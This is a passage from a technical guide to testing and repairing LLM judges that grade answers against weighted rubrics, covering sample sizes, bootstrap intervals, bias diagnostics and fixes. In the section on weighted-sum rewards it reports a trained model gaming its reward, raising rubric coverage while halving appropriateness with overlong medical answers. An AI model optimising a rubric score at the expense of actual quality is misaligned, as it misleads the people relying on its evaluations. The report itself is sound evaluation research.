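where $m$ is the average number of pairs per question and $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results for one question are, with 1 meaning identical. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.17 for whether a judge's verdict on the same item changed when the prompt did. That figure is for a different outcome and on a log-odds scale, so it is only a rough starting point.

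With six conflict pairs per question and a correlation of 0.17, the multiplier is 1.85, and we need about 598 pairs from 100 questions. If the correlation were 0.5, we would need about 1,130 pairs from 189 questions. If it were 1, the extra pairs per question would add no information, and we would need 323 questions. A small pilot can give a first estimate of the correlation, but it is safer to plan for a higher one.

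To calculate the interval afterwards, we resample questions instead of pairs. We draw as many questions as the test contains, at random with replacement, and keep every pair, answer order and rerun that belongs to each one. We then recalculate the result, repeat both steps a few thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When we compare prompts, we use the same drawn questions for every prompt.

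The unit of analysis is easy to get wrong. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of judges' sensitivity to wording, has 250 factuality items drawn from 125 questions. An earlier version of its analysis treated them as 250 separate sources because the script relied on the items' names. Correcting this didn't change the conclusions, but it could in a test with many pairs per question.

Resampling has limits of its own. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the method underestimates uncertainty when there are few groups, so 600 pairs from ten questions would still be a weak test. It also fails when every result is the same. A judge that named no winner in 102 independent null pairs would get an interval of zero width, although its true rate could be as high as 2.9%:

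$$1 - 0.05^{1/102} \approx 0.029.$$

Reruns don't replace new questions either. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, running 100 pairs ten times gives 1,000 verdicts, but a 70% rate is still uncertain by about 9 points. With 1,000 independent pairs, it would be uncertain by less than 3. Ayyagari found that the limited set of prompts, not variation between runs, accounted for most of the uncertainty in the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For 323 pairs, four prompts and two answer orders take 2,584 calls. Beyond that, money is usually better spent on new questions than on rerunning everything. Rerunning a random sample can measure the noise.

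### Why an interaction needs more

A tester may also want to know whether list order matters more under one set of weights than under the other. For example, a judge might notice a lightly weighted criterion only when it comes first. This is an interaction, and it is a difference between two differences:

$$(p_{70,\text{first}} - p_{70,\text{second}}) - (p_{30,\text{first}} - p_{30,\text{second}}),$$

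where each $p$ is the share of pairs that the more correct answer wins, and the labels give correctness's weight and its place on the list.

Suppose each of the four prompts gets its own 323 independent pairs, and all the rates are near 70%. Each rate is uncertain by about 5 points. The overall effect of position is uncertain by the same amount, because it is the difference between two averages of two rates. The interaction adds and subtracts all four rates without averaging them, so it is uncertain by about 10 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes four times as many pairs. Using the same pairs under all four prompts usually makes both estimates more precise, but the interaction is still harder to estimate.

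Interactions also tend to be smaller than the effects they modify. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gets its figure by combining the doubled error with an interaction half the size of the main effect. The research methods blog Data Colada works out a similar case. If 100 people in total are enough to detect an effect between two groups, showing that a second factor shrinks that effect by 70% takes 800 people in four groups, or four times as many per group. A tester who can run only a few hundred questions should probably make the effects of weight and position the main measures and treat the interaction as exploratory.

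Data Colada also warns against the common shortcut of concluding that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other isn't. Suppose position has a significant effect when correctness counts for 70% but not when it counts for 30%. The two estimates could be 6 and 5 points, one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. To find out whether the effect depends on the weights, the tester has to calculate an interval for the difference between the estimates.

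### From patterns to conclusions

Readers should start at the top of the table, because a judge that fails either of the first two checks may produce any of the later patterns for reasons unrelated to how it weighs the criteria.

| Pattern | Most likely conclusion | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Often picks the worse answer in dominance controls | The judge can't do the task in this form | Faulty pairs, or a prompt or output format that the judge misread |
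| Passes those controls but fails the correctness-only check | It misses the errors | Clumsy wording that distorts its view of correctness, or neglect of other errors that it does see |
| Follows one criterion under both sets of weights and both listing orders | Salience | Component scores that differ from people's, combined correctly |
| Follows whichever criterion comes first on the list | Position | An effect of scoring order, if the judge scores the criteria in the order listed |
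| Picks the same position after the answers swap places | Answer-order bias | Correct weighing on pairs that it finds less close |
| Responds to the weights in the right direction but too little | Partial obedience | Noise, or full obedience on some pairs and none on others |
| Picks the winner that the rule requires | The judge matches the rule on these pairs | A different rule that picks the same winners, or failure on other questions and wordings |

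A real judge will often fit several rows. In the earlier invented example, the judge favoured correctness overall, but it also responded somewhat to the weights and slightly to the list order. Reporting the size of each effect with its interval is more informative than giving the judge a single label.

Averages can hide answer-order bias. When each pair is judged in both orders, a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time under every prompt, and so is a judge that guesses. You can tell them apart only by counting how often each of the four possible outcomes across the two orders occurs. If the bias appears mainly in null pairs and close conflict pairs, the judge may be using position as a tie-breaker, and pairs with larger differences between the answers will show whether it follows the weights.

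If the judge follows the weights only some of the time, the reruns show how much of the problem is noise. If it always follows them on some pairs and never on others, the tester can look for what each group has in common, such as the subject or the size of the error. An overall score can hide large differences between types of question. In a study by Usami and colleagues, one judge passed the overall criteria on 485 questions but, under the strict prompt, scored only 0.377 on those that tested precise instruction-following.

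Before accepting that a judge matches the rule, the tester should look separately at the pairs on which likely alternative rules would pick a different winner from the rule. If only 20 of 600 pairs are of this kind, a judge using the wrong rule could still score almost 97%.

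## What to change when a judge neglects a criterion

A repair helps only if it fits the fault, so the table pairs each test result with a sensible first repair.

| Test result | First repair to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt doesn't determine the winner | State the weights, priorities or pass mark | Deciding what they should be |
| The judge misses the errors | Supply a reference answer, or have a program check the fact | A reliable answer for every question |
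| It scores each criterion well, but its verdict ignores one | Drop the verdict and combine the scores in code | Almost none |
| One criterion affects the score on another | Score each criterion in its own call | More calls |
| Good style makes up for a serious error, as the rule allows | Make correctness a pass/fail requirement | More ties, and more harm from wrong rejections |
| Scores depend on the order of the criteria | Average over several orders, or use separate calls | One call per order |
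| It misapplies a clear rule but has to give the verdict itself | Let it reason first | Longer outputs |

### Separate scores, combined by code

If a judge identifies the 85 °C error but still picks that answer, it may be enough to have the judge give all its component scores in one reply and use code to apply the weights. If one score also influences another, the judge should score each criterion in a separate call. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) makes separate calls the default in its open-source grading software.

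Separate calls weakened the halo effect in Sunkavalli's small experiment, but they don't necessarily make the scores more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared judging one criterion per call with judging all of them in one call, using nine sets of texts and 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. Three inexpensive judges gave a verdict on every criterion, and the researchers compared the verdicts with human labels.

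| Judge | Accuracy, one call minus separate calls | The same, without the essays | Verdicts that differed between formats | Verdicts that differed in a rerun | Cost of separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.82 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.23 times |

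Luna and Gemini did better with the whole rubric in one call only because they gained about 6 points on a set of essays by language learners. Without that set, no judge's difference between formats was clearly distinguishable from zero. Four of the 27 comparisons of one judge on one set showed a clear difference, two in favour of each format. Switching formats changed more individual verdicts than a rerun did, but the two runs were eight days apart and the models may have changed in between.

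Accuracy may also be a poor measure of the halo effect, because the human labels can contain one too.

Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because most of the cost comes from the text a judge writes about each criterion, which it writes in either format. Still, the results suggest starting with one call and adding the scores in code, and paying for separate calls only if the tests show that one criterion affects the score on another.

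### How a coded sum can still go wrong

If a language model combines the scores for each criterion, it can again neglect one. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, graded search results from 0 to 3 on four criteria, each in its own prompt, and combined the grades in two ways. In the first, a model read the query, the passage and the four grades and chose an overall grade. In the second, code added the grades and converted the total to an overall grade, with 10 to 12 points earning the top grade and 7 to 9 the next. Only the second method guarantees that every criterion counts as intended.

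An evaluation also needs a rule for criteria the judge can't score. *Autorubric* lets a judge reply that it can't assess a criterion, and in most of their experiments Rao and Callison-Burch left that criterion out. The total then depends only on the remaining criteria, so if the judge can't assess correctness in the Everest pair, only clarity counts.

A subtler fault is that equally weighted criteria can have unequal influence when each score is the probability that the answer meets a criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that this can happen even if the judge ranks answers correctly on each criterion. Suppose a right answer gets 0.6 for correctness and a wrong one gets 0.4, while a clear answer gets 0.9 for clarity and a clumsy one gets 0.1. With equal weights, the difference in clarity changes the total four times as much as the difference in correctness.

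*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) rescales the raw scores within each group of answers before adding them. In a group of only two answers, stretching the scores to the full range would turn even a trivial difference into the largest possible one. A fixed scale with a description of each level is safer for testing how a judge weighs criteria.

### Which weights are right

Code can apply weights perfectly, but the weights may be bad. Yang and colleagues propose deriving them by having a language model choose the more important of two criteria at a time, for each question. The model compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree.

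Suppose a rubric for the capital of France has three criteria: naming Paris, having a heading and ending in a friendly way. The model ranks the first above each of the others and has no preference between those two. The method turns every preference into a fixed ratio, here 3, and solves for the weights $w$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 3 \\ \tfrac13 & 1 & 1 \\ \tfrac13 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\,w = 3\,w, \qquad w = (0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2).$$

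With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly ending beats a plain correct one by two thirds to one third, but the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4 with the derived weights. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, the model repeats them all.

The researcher has to choose the size of the ratio, though, because the comparisons show only which criterion matters more, not how much more. At a ratio of 2, the weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two answers would tie.

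To test the method, Yang and colleagues varied only the weights and kept the criteria and the verdicts on each criterion fixed. The table shows how often the weighted sum picked the answer that the benchmark labels as better.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly by a model | Weights from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
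| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat questions | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

On average, weights from the comparisons gained 2.6 points over equal weights, while directly assigned weights gained only 0.2. Making all the comparisons in a single query lowered the JudgeBench result to 75.8%, below equal weights. The gains may be somewhat overstated because Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark, but accuracy was stable for ratios of 2 and above. Ten criteria take 90 queries, or 180 if the model has to repeat them. A tester runs these queries once per question, however many answers there are.

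Other evidence suggests that weights often matter little. One of the competing methods, which gives overlapping criteria less weight, beat equal weights by 0.9 to 2.7 points on all six benchmarks. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) applied the same weighting scheme to different rubrics, also with the criterion verdicts held fixed, and found no consistent gain. The largest improvement it reported was 0.27 points. The benefit probably depends on how many trivial or overlapping criteria a rubric contains.

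Like the reweighting in *JudgeProfile*, these experiments estimate which weights best predict people's preferences. They don't test whether a judge applies the weights in its prompt. If the prompt gives clarity a weight of 60% and the comparisons suggest 30%, whoever wrote the prompt has to decide which to use.

### The case for one overall score

Scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores can also make the result worse. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model during training on medical and scientific questions, both using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one, the judge checked each criterion separately, and code added the results with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding known pitfalls. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric,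 including those category labels, and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The model trained on the single rating did best overall, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

One of their sample rubrics shows why. It concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood, and has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion scores

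$$\frac{5.3 - 1.0}{5.3} \approx 0.81,$$

while an answer with the right dose that misses the three important explanations scores

$$\frac{5.3 - 3 \times 0.7}{5.3} \approx 0.60.$$

A judge giving one rating can recognise that a careful explanation of the wrong dose is worth little.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The separate checks were pass or fail, while the overall rating had ten levels, so the sum of the checks may have done worse because it recorded less detail. GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models' medical answers, which could favour a model trained to score well with it. The overall rating also did well on a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't have the second problem.

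*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) later found a similar result with more controls. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and changed only how the reward combined the criteria. It scored answers for coverage, using each question's own detailed rubric, and for appropriateness, using criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

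| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage and halved appropriateness. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case. Changing the weights or shortening the answers didn't help. Training on a single overall score recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, though every trained model in the table still scored well below the original on it. The single score also beat the sum in dialogue. In science, where many criteria require an actual derivation,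 it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

Both studies measure the quality of the trained model, not whether the judge followed its instructions. Training on a single score could produce a better model because the judge departed from poorly chosen weights. In the bicarbonate case, a judge that rejects the wrong dose breaks the rule but gives the more useful verdict.

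An overall score is therefore most attractive when the criteria interact, or when nobody has good grounds for the weights. But nobody can see how the judge reached it, so it could just as well reflect polish. If overall verdicts are better than the coded ones, a tester can use the model comparison described earlier to find the rule that fits them, such as a pass mark, and then code that rule.

### Making correctness a requirement

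A pass mark addresses the bicarbonate problem directly, because no amount of explanation can make up for the wrong dose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested a reward in which specific failures, such as delaying urgent care, cancel the credit for a whole group of criteria. Before training, the researchers edited answers to recommend an unnecessary, risky test. The weighted sum rose by 0.3 points because no criterion prohibited such a test, while the reward with failure conditions fell by 5.8. The conditions had less effect on the trained model. Removing them lowered its appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

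Strict requirements aren't always better than partial credit. Giving each group four levels of credit produced an appropriateness score of 36.3, almost the same as the 36.8 for pass or fail. When answers had to meet every criterion, all the sampled answers to a question got the same reward about two thirds of the time, so they couldn't be ranked by it.

Requirements also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects a criterion 5% of the time, independently for each one, an answer that meets ten requirements passes only 60% of the time:

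$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

It is best to reserve pass marks for the one or two criteria that nothing should offset.

### When the judge misses the error

None of these rules helps if the judge treats 85 °C as correct. The obvious fix is to give it a reference answer, and Gunjal and colleagues provide some evidence for this. A model trained on a judge's overall ratings scored 23.9% on medical questions when the judge saw only the question and the answer, and 31.7% when it also saw a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* supplies a separate written reference for each criterion, which specifies exactly what to check. As described earlier, a judge may still follow its training over a reference that contradicts it.

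A program is safer for checking facts with a simple form. It can extract the temperature from each Everest answer and accept anything from, say, 68 to 72 °C, so the judge only has to assess clarity.

Worked examples can help when the judge grades too strictly or too leniently. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five graded examples before it marked university chemistry answers. Its accuracy on 819 decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, though it made 32 new mistakes while correcting 54 earlier ones.

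Switching to a more capable judge is not a fully reliable fix. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* replaced each of its three inexpensive judges with a more expensive model from the same company.

| Costlier judge | Change in accuracy | The same, without the essays | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.1 points | +0.5 | 8.0 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.8 points | −1.6 | 3.0 times |
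| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +3.4 points | +1.5 | 3.5 times |

Two of the more expensive models were older than the ones they replaced, and the study didn't test the companies' flagship models, so a larger upgrade might help more.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. The study included Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. The researchers took the 84 graded judgments on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 12 from each of seven sets. The three inexpensive judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). Independent errors would have produced about 50%. The costlier judges repeated it in 95% of theirs. Combining the three judges' verdicts never clearly beat the best single judge.

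*Judging the Judges* combines two judges by giving more influence to the more confident one, which can reduce noise but can't correct an error they share. Before replacing a judge, a tester should check the labels and the wording of the criterion. Jev made 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, but in 62 of those cases the raters had disagreed with each other, so some may not be errors.

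### Wording, reasoning and order

Changes to the prompt take little effort, so they are worth trying early, but their effects vary. A stricter prompt improved one of Uyar's two judges and made the other worse. In Pan and colleagues' tests, letting judges reason first nearly eliminated rule violations when they worked from exact lists of results, but helped less when they had to read real answers.

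Increasing reasoning effort may help little if the judge already reasons. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, going from medium to high effort changed each judge's overall accuracy by at most half a point, while raising costs by 25% for Luna, 33% for DeepSeek and 108% for Gemini. The study didn't run any judge with reasoning off, so it doesn't measure the effect of turning reasoning on.

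Averaging over criterion orders is worth the extra runs only if the tests found an order effect. Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes that effect without averaging. Rao and Callison-Burch tested several judges and settings and found no set of fixes that worked for every judge.

### Testing the repaired judge

A tester who tries several repairs on the same pairs will tend to pick a lucky one. Suppose five rewordings of the prompt have no real effect, and the judge's true accuracy on conflict pairs is 60% with each. On 100 pairs, if the results vary independently, the best of the five will score about 66% on average. Retesting that one on new pairs would probably show that the improvement isn't real. The new pairs should come from new questions, because a prompt adjusted until the judge gets the Everest question right may fail on a question about drug doses.

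The new set should again include pairs that each criterion ought to decide, because a judge that now rejects every factual slip may have stopped considering clarity. It should also include dominance controls and null pairs, since stricter instructions can make a judge rate unequal answers as ties.

The other tests to repeat depend on the repair. If code now combines the scores, the tester doesn't need to estimate the weights behind the verdicts again, but should still check the component scores against people's grades. If the judge still gives the verdict, the tester should repeat the four prompts that pair each weighting with each listing order.

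After a model update, a smaller check can come first:

1. Rerun a fixed sample of old pairs several times to measure the new noise level.
2. Ask about each criterion alone, to see whether the judge still detects the differences.
3. Run conflict pairs that each criterion should win, under both sets of weights.

If any result falls outside its earlier interval, the full test should be run. The fixed sample should not be used in any later work on the prompt.

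Providers don't always announce updates. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's verdicts on identical requests sent eight days apart under the same model name. The verdicts matched 80.4% of the time, compared with 86% to 87% for runs on the same day, even though those runs used different reasoning settings. The service also counted a different number of input tokens for the same text in 98 of 103 cases, so something had changed on the provider's side. A tester who relies on a judge for months should therefore repeat the short check on a schedule as well as after announced updates.
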